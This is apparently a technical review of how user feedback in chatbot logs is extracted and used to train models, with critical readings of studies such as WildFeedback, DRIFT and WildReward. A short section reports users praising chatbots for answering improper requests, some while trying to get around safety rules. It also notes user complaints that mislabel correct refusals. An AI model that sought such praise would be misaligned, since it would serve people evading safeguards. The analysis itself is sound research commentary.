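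They also argue that feedback has become more common as chatbots have improved. Their sample had about 41 instances of negative feedback per 100 conversations, compared with 11 per 100 for the 2019 Self-Feeding Chatbot. But the earlier users were crowdworkers making small talk, who had less reason to insist on a right answer than someone who needs working code.

### How well the first extractor worked

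Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to label the conversations automatically. In the prompt, they described the five categories, gave a short example of each and asked for the user's exact words. They counted a span of text as correct if it lay within a span the researcher had marked and was at least half its length.

The model marked 134 spans, and 58 were correct. Two measures describe this result. Precision is the share of the model's spans that were right, and recall is the share of the hand-marked spans that it found:

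precision = 58 / 134 = 0.43

recall = 58 / 101 = 0.57

The paper gives recall as 0.58 and, after repeatedly resampling the data, reports margins of 0.06 for recall and 0.05 for precision. Counting only the 38 spans that also had the right category lowers precision to 0.28 and recall to 0.38. The model never used the category for errors without a correction, although the researcher had found 13. But it never confused praise with a complaint, so its polarity labels were more reliable than its categories. Many of the spans counted as wrong were debatable.

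The researchers then extracted 173,859 examples from the whole collection. If the extractor did as well there as on the 223 conversations, the dataset would look like this:

| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | 173,859 × 0.43 | 75,000 |
| Real feedback in the right category | 173,859 × 0.28 | 49,000 |
| Examples that aren't feedback | 173,859 − 75,000 | 99,000 |
| Feedback the extractor missed | 75,000 / 0.57 − 75,000 | 57,000 |

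The assumption is doubtful because the hand-labelled sample came from the start of the file and left out offensive conversations and other languages, while the full run covered the whole collection. With the margin of 0.05 alone, the first estimate could be anywhere from 66,000 to 83,000. Still, more than half of the examples probably weren't feedback by the researchers' own definition. Models trained on the data improved anyway, as the next section describes.

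The team also tried other prompts, including one that left out the categories and asked for any text that indicated how satisfied the user was, with a score from 1 to 5. The model marked 693 spans, and none matched the hand labels. It often marked the user's original request, which can't be feedback because it came before any answer. The researchers conclude that detailed categories help. That is plausible, but the new prompt also changed the task from finding feedback to finding signs of satisfaction, so removing the categories may not explain the whole difference.

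Cutting the list to two categories, rephrasing and praise, didn't help either. The model used categories that weren't on the list, such as "Asking for Assistance", and precision for rephrasings was 0.17 when the category had to match. The model's confidence scores were useless because it gave over 96% of its examples the top score.

Liu and colleagues wrote a longer prompt with worked examples and had GPT-4o-mini label every user message after the first. On their fully labelled conversations, it did better than the 2024 prompt:

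| Labels | Accuracy, 2024 prompt | Accuracy, new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or none | 31.5% | 41.6% |
| Positive, negative or none | 30.1% | 55.4% |
| Five categories or none | 22.3% | 49.0% |

In the first row, the new prompt had a precision of 0.61, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 41.6%. Labelling every message as feedback would have been right 67% of the time, because about two-thirds of the messages in that test contained feedback. Accuracy can't rise as the labels get finer, since a label of "negative" can't be right unless the message contains feedback, yet the new prompt's accuracy rises to 55.4% in the second row. The rows probably come from different runs or different sets of messages. The table is reasonable evidence that the new prompt was better, but not of how accurate it would be on another company's logs.

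### Classifiers from 2026

The most careful recent system labels sessions with coding agents. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The model read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. It had to support each episode it reported with quotations and message numbers.

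When the researchers read 100 of the extracted episodes, they found two recurring mistakes. Sometimes the model reported behaviour as bad though the developer hadn't objected to it. Other times it attributed a fault to the agent based on something that nobody could establish from the log, such as the contents of a missing file. The researchers added a second pass, in which the model checked whether the quotations supported each claim. This pass kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes, or 53.9%.

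Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes. All the quotations were genuine, and 93% of the episodes were real. The experts also read 30 sessions and rated how completely the system had covered them on a scale from 0 to 2. The average rating was 1.77.

Biswas and Lin used Qwen3-30B, an open model, to label 489,283 replies as accepting an answer, checking it, challenging it or none of these. One person reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging.

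| Work | Labelling model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) | Mixtral-8x7B | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, in two passes | 0.93 | Not measured; coverage rated 1.77 out of 2 |
| Biswas and Lin | Qwen3-30B | 0.89 for checking, 0.92 for challenging | Not measured |

Some of the improvement is surely real, since the models are much stronger, but the tests also became easier. In the two older studies, people labelled the conversations first and the model had to find the same passages. In the two newer ones, people decided whether to accept the model's labels, and a reviewer may accept a borderline label that they wouldn't have assigned themselves. Biswas and Lin state that their check can't measure recall or show whether two people would apply the labels consistently.

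A developer can estimate recall by also checking a sample of the messages that the model did not flag. Suppose the model flags 200 of 1,000 messages with a precision of 0.9, so 180 are real feedback. Someone reads 100 of the other 800 and finds 5 that the model missed, which suggests about 40 in total. Recall is then roughly 180 / 220, or 0.82. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 5 misses.

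Labels for rare categories are still hard to check. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the 2025 study's, reports a test of a labeller from the GPT-5 family on 90 conversations. The labeller's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.80 for "no feedback" and 0.78 for explicit praise. It assigned "explicit negative feedback" only 15 times, too few to judge how well it did on that category. And 60 of the 90 conversations had simulated users, who praise chatbots far more than real people do. A developer who mainly wants to find complaints should add conversations likely to contain them to the test set, and report the results for those separately from the random sample's.

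### When dissatisfaction doesn't show in the text

All these tests compare a model with outside readers, who can't know how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify the messages that came right after those answers, which made up 17.8% of the 824 messages.

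The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision as it goes from flagging only the cases it is most confident about to flagging everything. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given the user's message. The best method, a small model trained on the task, reached about 33%. A version of that model given only the chatbot's answer scored 32%, so adding the user's reaction barely improved the score.

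Context helped some methods and hurt others. When GPT-5.1 was also given the chatbot's answer, its score fell to about 20%, and in one example it seems to have misclassified a change of subject as annoyance. The score of one method that detects unusual messages rose from 20% to 33% when it compared the message with the user's previous one. For instance, a user who had asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop replied to the result with "SHORTER".

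The dataset is small, and some messages may contain no reaction, in which case no reader could have done better. That still seriously limits labelling from text, and developers shouldn't use messages without feedback as positive examples.

Predicting satisfaction before the user replies is also difficult. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* compares models' predictions with the ratings that 90 Chinese users gave to 6,474 answers. The models saw the conversation up to and including each answer. General-purpose judges had an F1 of 0.17 to 0.30 at identifying the answers that users disliked. A judge that also had a summary of the user's earlier ratings reached 0.37.

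### Praise for answers to improper requests

Even a correct label can mislead a developer about the quality of an answer. Liu and colleagues used their classifier to collect three groups of requests from both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat: 1,000 whose answers users praised, 1,000 whose answers users complained about, and 1,000 chosen at random. They scored the requests with an automatic toxicity detector. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering improper requests that it might have refused.

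The researchers also scored requests on qualities such as how specific they were and how much problem-solving they needed. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, requests that led to praise had the lowest average score, 0.18 against 0.31 for random requests. Many came from people who were trying to get around the chatbot's safety rules and used praise to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones, 0.33 against 0.31, perhaps because users were thanking the chatbot for handling a demanding task.

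The classifier probably put some ordinary messages in the praised group by mistake, which would make the real difference in toxicity larger than the measured one. Refusals explain few of the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of answers in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

A better classifier wouldn't solve this problem, because these users really were pleased. Before treating praise as evidence of a good answer, a developer has to check separately whether the chatbot should have given that answer.

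## Training on whether feedback was positive or negative

Once developers have labelled their logs, they can train only on whether feedback was positive or negative and ignore the rest of what users said. A thank-you marks the previous answer as good, and "That's wrong" marks it as bad. Developers can fine-tune a model on the praised answers, use KTO to train it on individual good and bad answers, build preference pairs for DPO, or train a reward model to predict how satisfied users will be.

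A positive-or-negative label is a crude measure of an answer's quality. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) points out that users may accept an answer they are partly dissatisfied with, or reject a correct answer for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Fine-tuning on praised answers

The simplest method is to train a model to reproduce the answers that users praised. In their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with 8,448 examples of praise that their extractor had found in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They trained three models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters. Each trained model and its untuned version then wrote the final answer to conversations from OpenAssistant, a separate public dataset. One annotator compared 100 pairs of answers per model without knowing which version had written each answer.

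| Model | Wins over the untuned version, human annotator | Wins, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 69% | 65% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 81.5% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 78% |

With 100 comparisons per model, the human evaluation results have a margin of error of eight or nine points, so they don't show which model size gained most.

The bigger problem is that the baseline models were untuned, so they had learned to continue text rather than act as assistants. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions, or write both sides of a conversation. Training on almost any chat logs teaches it to answer and then stop, so outperforming it is only weak evidence of the value of praise.

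The more informative comparison is with a 7B model that the researchers trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats. It learned the chat format too, but nobody had selected its examples for praise. Three automatic judges compared each trained model with the untuned one:

| Training of the 7B model | Eurus-RM-7B | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chats | 64% | 68% | 75% |
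| Praised answers | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Praised answers, then KTO with complaints added | 74% | 75% | 79% |

A model no better than the untuned one would win about 50% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, training on random chats raised the win rate by 25 points and training on praised answers raised it by 28, so selecting for praise added only 3 points. With Eurus as the judge, selecting for praise added 6 points of a 20-point gain.

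All three judges favoured the praised answers, so the benefit is probably real but small. The researchers tested it on one model, without human judges, and never compared the two trained models directly. Part of the benefit may also have come from selecting better chatbots. The logs came from 25 models, and if users thanked the stronger ones more often, a developer could have got some of the same benefit by choosing conversations with those models.

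### KTO: learning from single good and bad answers

Fine-tuning on praise leaves out the complaints, which outnumbered praise by about 15 to 1 in these logs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced KTO, which uses both and needs only one labelled answer per prompt. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

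The method starts by measuring how much the policy has changed its probability of giving an answer:

d(x, y) = log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability under the policy and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. At the start d is 0. It becomes positive if the answer gets likelier and negative if it gets less likely. KTO then gives each answer a value v:

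good answer: v = λ_D × σ( β × (d − z₀) )

bad answer: v = λ_U × σ( β × (z₀ − d) )

loss = average of (λ − v)

- σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how quickly the value levels off. A common setting is 0.1.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers. The λ in the loss is whichever applies to the answer.
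- z₀ is the reference point, the policy's average drift from the frozen copy, measured as KL divergence. Calculating it exactly is slow, so developers estimate it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

Suppose β is 0.1, the weights are 1 and z₀ is 0. If a praised answer becomes ten times more likely, d is 2.3 and its loss falls from 0.50 to 0.44. But if the policy has drifted so much in general that z₀ is also 2.3, the loss is still 0.50. General drift therefore doesn't reduce the loss, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

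The logistic function also flattens at both ends, so an answer has little effect on training when d is very far from z₀. This helps with noisy labels. If an answer is labeled "good" but is extremely unlikely under the policy, the label may well be wrong, and KTO mostly ignores it. But the answer could also be correct and of a kind that is difficult for the policy, in which case the policy fails to learn something it needs.

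When one class is much larger, the weights should compensate. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U)

between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of good and bad answers. With 15 bad answers to each good one and λ_U set to 1, this becomes λ_D / 15, so λ_D should be between 15 and 22.5. At 15, the two classes have equal total weight. The researchers found this range by experiment, and suggest going below it when avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, as with toxicity. Such high weights make errors in the praise labels costly: one mistaken "good" label counts as much as 15 to 22 mistaken "bad" ones. Developers should therefore check the praise labels most carefully.

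KTO handled imbalance well in tests. The researchers discarded 90% of the good answers from a dataset, set λ_D to 13.33, and got a better 7B model than DPO produced from the full data. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. The resulting KTO model won 63.1% of comparisons with reference answers, against 60.0% for DPO on all the data, though the margins of error were nearly four points. The labels in these tests came from existing preference datasets, not from complaints in chat logs. The imbalance test also didn't include a ratio as extreme as 15 to 1.

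Don-Yehiya and colleagues dealt with the imbalance by sampling fewer complaints. They used only messages that pointed out an error, with or without a correction, because they considered these the strongest negative signals. Applying KTO to the 7B model already trained on praise added one to four points (last row of the table above). They didn't check whether more training without the complaints would have produced the same gain. Liu and colleagues used KTO as a baseline for methods that also train on the content of feedback.

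### DPO: learning from pairs

DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, requires two answers to the same prompt. Its loss is

average of −log σ( β × d(x, y_w) − β × d(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the better answer, y_l is the worse one, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in KTO. This is the penalty for training a Bradley-Terry reward model, with β × d in place of the reward model's score.

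The substitution works because of a relationship between rewards and policies. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty satisfies

r(x, y) = β × d(x, y) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is impractical to calculate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, provided both answers are to the same prompt. A developer therefore can't pair an answer that one user praised with an answer to a different question that another user disliked.

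At the start of training, both values of d are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.49 once the better answer has become ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update. The loss depends only on the difference between the two values of d, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor.

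A complaint supplies only the worse answer, and the developer has to get a better one from somewhere else.

### WildFeedback: a stronger model writes the better answer

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to find signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in WildChat. Of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn, 13,582 contained dissatisfaction and 5,447 satisfaction. They turned dissatisfied messages into pairs as follows:

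1. Take the conversation up to the answer that caused the complaint, and use it as the prompt.
2. Mark that answer as the worse one.
3. Have GPT-4 summarise what the user wanted, such as a shorter answer.
4. Have GPT-4 write a new answer with that summary as its instructions, along with a reminder to be safe. Mark this as the better one.

This produced 20,281 pairs. Polarity determines which answer to reject, but the third step also uses the content of the feedback.

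In another version, the model being trained wrote both answers and saw the summary when writing only one of them. Small models followed the users' wishes about half the time, so the researchers discarded the pairs that failed a check by GPT-4, leaving between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs per model. They kept all the pairs with GPT-4's answers, although GPT-4 followed the users' wishes only somewhat over 70% of the time, so many of those pairs may be wrong.

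They trained three models by supervised fine-tuning on the better answers, then DPO. These were already chat models, so the untuned baseline was stronger than in the 2024 study. The researchers also included a more useful comparison, UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4 instead of users, and regenerated its answers so that the same models wrote the answers in both datasets. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions with an AI judge, corrected for answer length.

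| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback, GPT-4's answers | WildFeedback, GPT-4's answers | UltraFeedback, model's own answers | WildFeedback, model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 42.6% |

Training without any user feedback produced most of the improvement. WildFeedback usually added another one to four points, but with GPT-4's answers, Qwen 2 did slightly worse after training on WildFeedback than on UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, UltraFeedback was also ahead in three of the four comparisons for Phi 3 and LLaMA 3. So Shi and colleagues' conclusion that WildFeedback consistently outperforms UltraFeedback is too strong. The two datasets also have different prompts, so some of WildFeedback's advantage may come from using real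 conversations rather than from the complaints.

On 540 test cases from WildFeedback, LLaMA 3 trained on the GPT-4 version of that dataset beat the model trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% to 38.8%. This test favours WildFeedback because, although the test users weren't in the training data, their requests came from the same source and resembled the training requests.

### DRIFT: the model writes its own better answer

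*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a stronger model. It used the WildFeedback labels, which identified roughly 10,500 conversations with dissatisfaction, 4,400 with satisfaction, and 491 cases in which a revised answer satisfied a previously dissatisfied user.

They first trained on those 491 natural pairs. Then, in each round, they gave the current policy a user's complaint and an instruction to improve, and had it write a new answer. They treated the new answer as the better one and the answer the user had disliked as the worse one. They trained on these pairs with DPO, then used the updated policy to write new answers for the next round. This method uses complaints, which are plentiful, and needs almost no praise.

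The DRIFT paper compares its method with two other ways of making preference pairs. SPIN uses answers that satisfied users as the preferred answers and the policy's own answers as the rejected ones. In IterDPO, the policy writes both answers, one of them after seeing the user's complaint. The scores below are for Qwen2.5 models after two rounds of training, tested on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users.

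| Method | Better answer | Worse answer | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | Logged answer that satisfied a user | Policy's own | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| IterDPO | Policy's own, after seeing the complaint | Policy's own, without seeing it | 46.2 | 51.4 |
| DRIFT | Policy's own, after seeing the complaint | Logged answer that a user disliked | 51.7 | 58.3 |

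SPIN trained on only about 4,000 examples, while the other two methods used all the conversations with dissatisfied users. When every method used about 4,000 examples, DRIFT's lead over IterDPO shrank to 2.1 points for the 7B model and 1.0 for the 14B.

The paper's abstract reports the 7B model's three-point gain on WildBench as 6.23% because it gives gains relative to the starting score. The abstract's largest gains for the 14B model come from UltraFeedback, which contains no feedback from real users. On AlpacaEval 2, DRIFT raised the 7B model's win rate from 37.7% to 46.6%, but the model also began writing longer answers, and the win rate corrected for length rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%. Gemma 3, which is from a different model family, gained 1.0 point on WildBench after one round and 0.1 after two.

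A further test suggests that most of the gain came from knowing that a user had disliked the old answer. The 7B model still scored 51.0 when the policy wrote its better answers without seeing the complaint or the instruction to improve.

It is less clear that the user's dislike mattered. WildChat's answers come from older OpenAI models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model of that generation, scored 30.0 on WildBench. Qwen2.5 could probably improve on many of those answers whether or not anyone had complained. DRIFT also worked about as well on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had chosen the worse answers. Using randomly chosen logged answers as the worse ones would show what the complaints add, as the random chats did for praise.

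The same age gap may explain why SPIN's scores fell by more than ten points, since it trained a newer model to imitate an older, weaker one. Wang and colleagues argue instead that SPIN's training signal fades as the policy comes to resemble the fixed set of praised answers, but that would more easily explain a model that stops improving than one that gets worse. Developers who fine-tune on praised answers face the same risk whenever the model in training is better than the one that wrote the answers.

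### WildReward: grades instead of two labels

A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, which lets a developer apply old feedback to new prompts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained one on WildChat without any preference pairs. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classified about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. The researchers therefore looked for weaker signs of approval and sorted the messages into four grades:

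1. explicit rejection
2. correction of an error
3. positive engagement, such as a relevant follow-up question
4. explicit satisfaction

They reclassified 12,310 ambiguous messages as positive because the user had praised a nearby answer on a similar subject, and discarded the rest. This left about 186,000 graded answers, which form the WildFB dataset that Li and colleagues later sorted into Fix, Spec and Null. The third grade is the most doubtful because it can reward incomplete answers.

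The grades have an order, but nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. The reward model therefore estimates three probabilities: that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. For an answer with grade y, the loss is

−Σ [ 1(y > k) × log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) × log(1 − P(y > k)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

where 1(y > k) is 1 if the grade is above k and 0 if not, and P(y > k) is the model's estimate. The final score is 1 plus the three probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6.

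The table compares the version with 8 billion parameters with the best of eight conventional reward models on each benchmark. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
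| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward came first on two of the seven tests. Its clearest win was on the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model prefers a correct answer over a longer or better formatted one. This is a good result for a model trained without paid comparisons, and some of the models it was compared with had 70 billion parameters. But WildReward started from Qwen3, which is newer than the base models of most of the others. Training Qwen3 on annotators' preference pairs would have shown how much of the result came from user feedback.

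Users often complain when a chatbot refuses an improper request, even if the refusal is right, so their feedback can label a good response as bad. Correcting just 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the dataset, raised the 4B reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97.0% to 72.0%. Developers should test a reward model on both kinds of request.

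Peng and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. They then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 20,000 new prompts. During training, the model generated eight answers to each prompt, and the answers that WildReward scored highest and lowest formed a pair. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, was used to choose the pairs. When the researchers made the pairs in advance, from four answers per prompt, the average was only 58.6. They suggest that fixed pairs stop matching the model as training changes it.

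Scores like these are riskier as a direct target for reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production team whose models predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The share of positive labels differed greatly between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict approval from the task alone. The team used these scores only to help rank sampled answers. Ranking answers to the same prompt avoids this problem because they all belong to the same task.

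### Which feedback suits which method

| Feedback | Suitable use |
|---|---|
| Praise | Supervised fine-tuning, or a good example in KTO, after checking that the chatbot should have given the answer |
| Error pointed out, with or without a correction | A bad example in KTO, or the worse answer in a DPO pair if a better one is available |
| Rephrased request | A DPO pair if the later answer is better; otherwise a weak bad example |
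| Request for clarification | Leave out of two-way labels |
| Related follow-up question | Leave out, or use as a middle grade after checking it against users' ratings |
| A mixture of strong and mild reactions | A reward model trained on grades |

When a user rephrases a request, the log contains two answers, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues assume that the later one is better. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, assume only that answers given after feedback are better on average. In a particular conversation, the model may misunderstand the feedback, or the user may have moved on to the next step or changed their mind. A developer should therefore check for these three possibilities before using a pair of answers.

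- **The request must be the same.** When the user who got the wrong party date writes, "Please write an invitation for the 14th of June," both answers can go under the original request. If the user instead asks for a short, funny invitation, that is an optional refinement, and the pair doesn't belong under the original wording.
- **The later answer must be better.** Thanks from the user is good evidence, but it is rare: the DRIFT data had only 491 cases in which a revision satisfied the user. Otherwise a person or a separate model should compare the two answers. Silence doesn't settle it, because the user may have given up.
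- **The later answer must make sense on its own.** If it begins with an apology for getting the date wrong, the developer should remove the apology or discard the pair. Otherwise the model may learn to apologise for mistakes it hasn't made.

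## Training on what the feedback says

"That's wrong" and "No, the party is on the 14th" are both negative feedback, so the methods in the previous section would use them in the same way, to make the chatbot's invitation less likely. But a negative signal alone doesn't show which of the many other possible invitations should become more likely. The correction provides this information by identifying the wrong detail and giving the right one.

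Developers can use this extra information in three ways. They can have a model rewrite the answer using the feedback, then train on the rewritten answer. They can infer a user's general preferences from many past conversations. Or they can train the model to answer as it would have if it had seen the feedback beforehand. Tests of these methods have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers compared them with different baselines.

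### An early comparison of ratings, comments and reasons

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, collected several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. Crowdworkers asked chatbots for help with tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts, and most of the chatbots could search the internet. After each reply, the crowdworkers marked it as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they wrote what was wrong and picked a reason: a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. Depending on the reason, they then supplied a better query, selected the relevant search result or wrote a better reply.

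The researchers trained two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters on different parts of this feedback. Crowdworkers then talked to the new versions. The table shows the percentage of replies they judged good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good or bad ratings, best method | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Suggested replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
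| Repairs to the part that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Repairs and ratings together | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Comments did slightly worse than bare ratings, but the comparison is partly between training methods, so it may not count against the idea that content helps. Xu and colleagues used the comments crudely, by training the chatbot to predict the comment itself, while they used the ratings to train a classifier that steered the chatbot's choice of each word. Feedback worked best when it identified the part that had failed and included a repair for that part.

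These crowdworkers answered detailed questions after every reply because it was their job. Xu and colleagues warned that members of the public might stop using a chatbot if they had to do the same.

Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, found a better use for comments in the same data. They trained a separate model to take a conversation, a bad reply and the user's comment, and write a better reply. Some comments, such as "You are talking nonsense!", identify a bad reply but don't indicate what a good one would be. Comments are more useful when they suggest what to say, as when a user objects to a sudden change of topic and suggests talking about fruit drinks. The researchers therefore kept only the cases in which the chatbot's next reply resembled the comment, as a sign that a model could act on it. Adding the corrected replies to the training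 data improved the chatbot.

### Rewritten answers against fresh ones

A rewritten answer may be better than the original because of the user's complaint, or because a stronger model wrote it. To separate these explanations, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 answers that users had complained about from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another 1,000 from WildChat, and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each. It wrote a fresh answer from the user's request alone, and a rewritten answer from the request, the original answer and the complaint.

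A reward model then scored the answers twice, once with the complaint added to the request and once with the request alone. The table shows how often the first answer in each pair scored higher.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint in view | LMSYS, request alone | WildChat, complaint in view | WildChat, request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh against original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewritten against original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
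| Rewritten against fresh | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Logged next answer against original | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

GPT-4o-mini's answers did no better when it saw the user's complaint than when it started afresh, even when the reward model took the complaint into account. When the reward model judged by the request alone, the answers rewritten in light of the complaint lost heavily to the fresh ones. On WildChat, they also lost slightly more often than they won against the original answers, which came from older models.

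This is partly expected, since a vegan recipe is an odd answer to someone who asked only for pasta. But training on that recipe pairs it with only the original request, so the low figures are a reason to expect problems.

The 48% is harder to explain. GPT-4o-mini might not have made the older models' mistakes anyway, in which case the complaint added little and the faulty answer was a poor draft to start from. Also, the judge was a reward model rather than the users who had complained, and it may have underweighted their complaints.

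Liu and colleagues next used supervised fine-tuning to train two 7B models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of GPT-4o-mini's answers in each run. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, whose requests are about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers. The baseline was KTO, which used only polarity.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
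|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS: KTO | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS: fresh answers, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: fresh answers, after complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS: rewritten answers | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat: KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat: fresh answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
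| WildChat: fresh answers, after complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat: rewritten answers | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Comparing models trained on rewritten answers with models trained on fresh answers to the same requests isolates the effect of the feedback's content. Rewriting raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases and left the fourth unchanged, but it lowered the WildBench score in all four, by between 4 and 20 points. After training on rewritten answers, Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before training. Mistral scored far higher than before, but it gained even more from fresh answers, so its improvement can't be attributed to the complaints. Liu and colleagues also rescored Vicuna's WildChat versions with WildBench's own judging instructions, and the version trained on rewritten answers again scored lowest.

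Choosing requests that had led to complaints didn't reliably help either. With fresh answers, it improved MT-Bench scores for Vicuna but lowered them for Mistral. (The paper's text reports an improvement in three of four settings, but its table shows two.) On WildBench, training on random requests always worked at least as well, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. KTO mostly did worse than the other methods, but it wasn't trained on answers from GPT-4o-mini, so this isn't a fair test of polarity against content.

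Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Training that targets complaints may help with MT-Bench's easier questions but not with WildBench's harder ones. Alternatively, a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow WildBench's requests less closely, because those requests are more fully specified. The second explanation fits the reward model's scores better. The rewritten answers were already poor answers to the requests as written, and supervised fine-tuning taught the models to copy those answers in full.

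### RLHI: rewrites and rewards based on a user's history

Researchers at Meta got better results from rewriting. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). Its two variants both use a "persona", a summary of a user's preferences that a language model writes from that user's past conversations.

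The first variant, user-guided rewrites, starts with messages in which users try again and give feedback, which made up 26.5% of user messages in WildChat. Llama 3.1 8B uses each message to revise its answer, and the two versions form a preference pair. The researchers drop the pair if a reward model scores the revision below the original, and they also filter for general quality. They then train the same Llama model on the remaining pairs with DPO, adding the persona to the prompt. The model can therefore learn to favor short answers for users who like them without favoring them for everyone.

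In the second variant, user-based rewards, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them, taking the persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair, so this variant doesn't require a complaint about a particular answer. If a user often asks for statistics, for example, answers containing statistics should score higher.

In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 49.9% preferred full answers and 36.0% preferred concise ones, so a single default length would disappoint many people.

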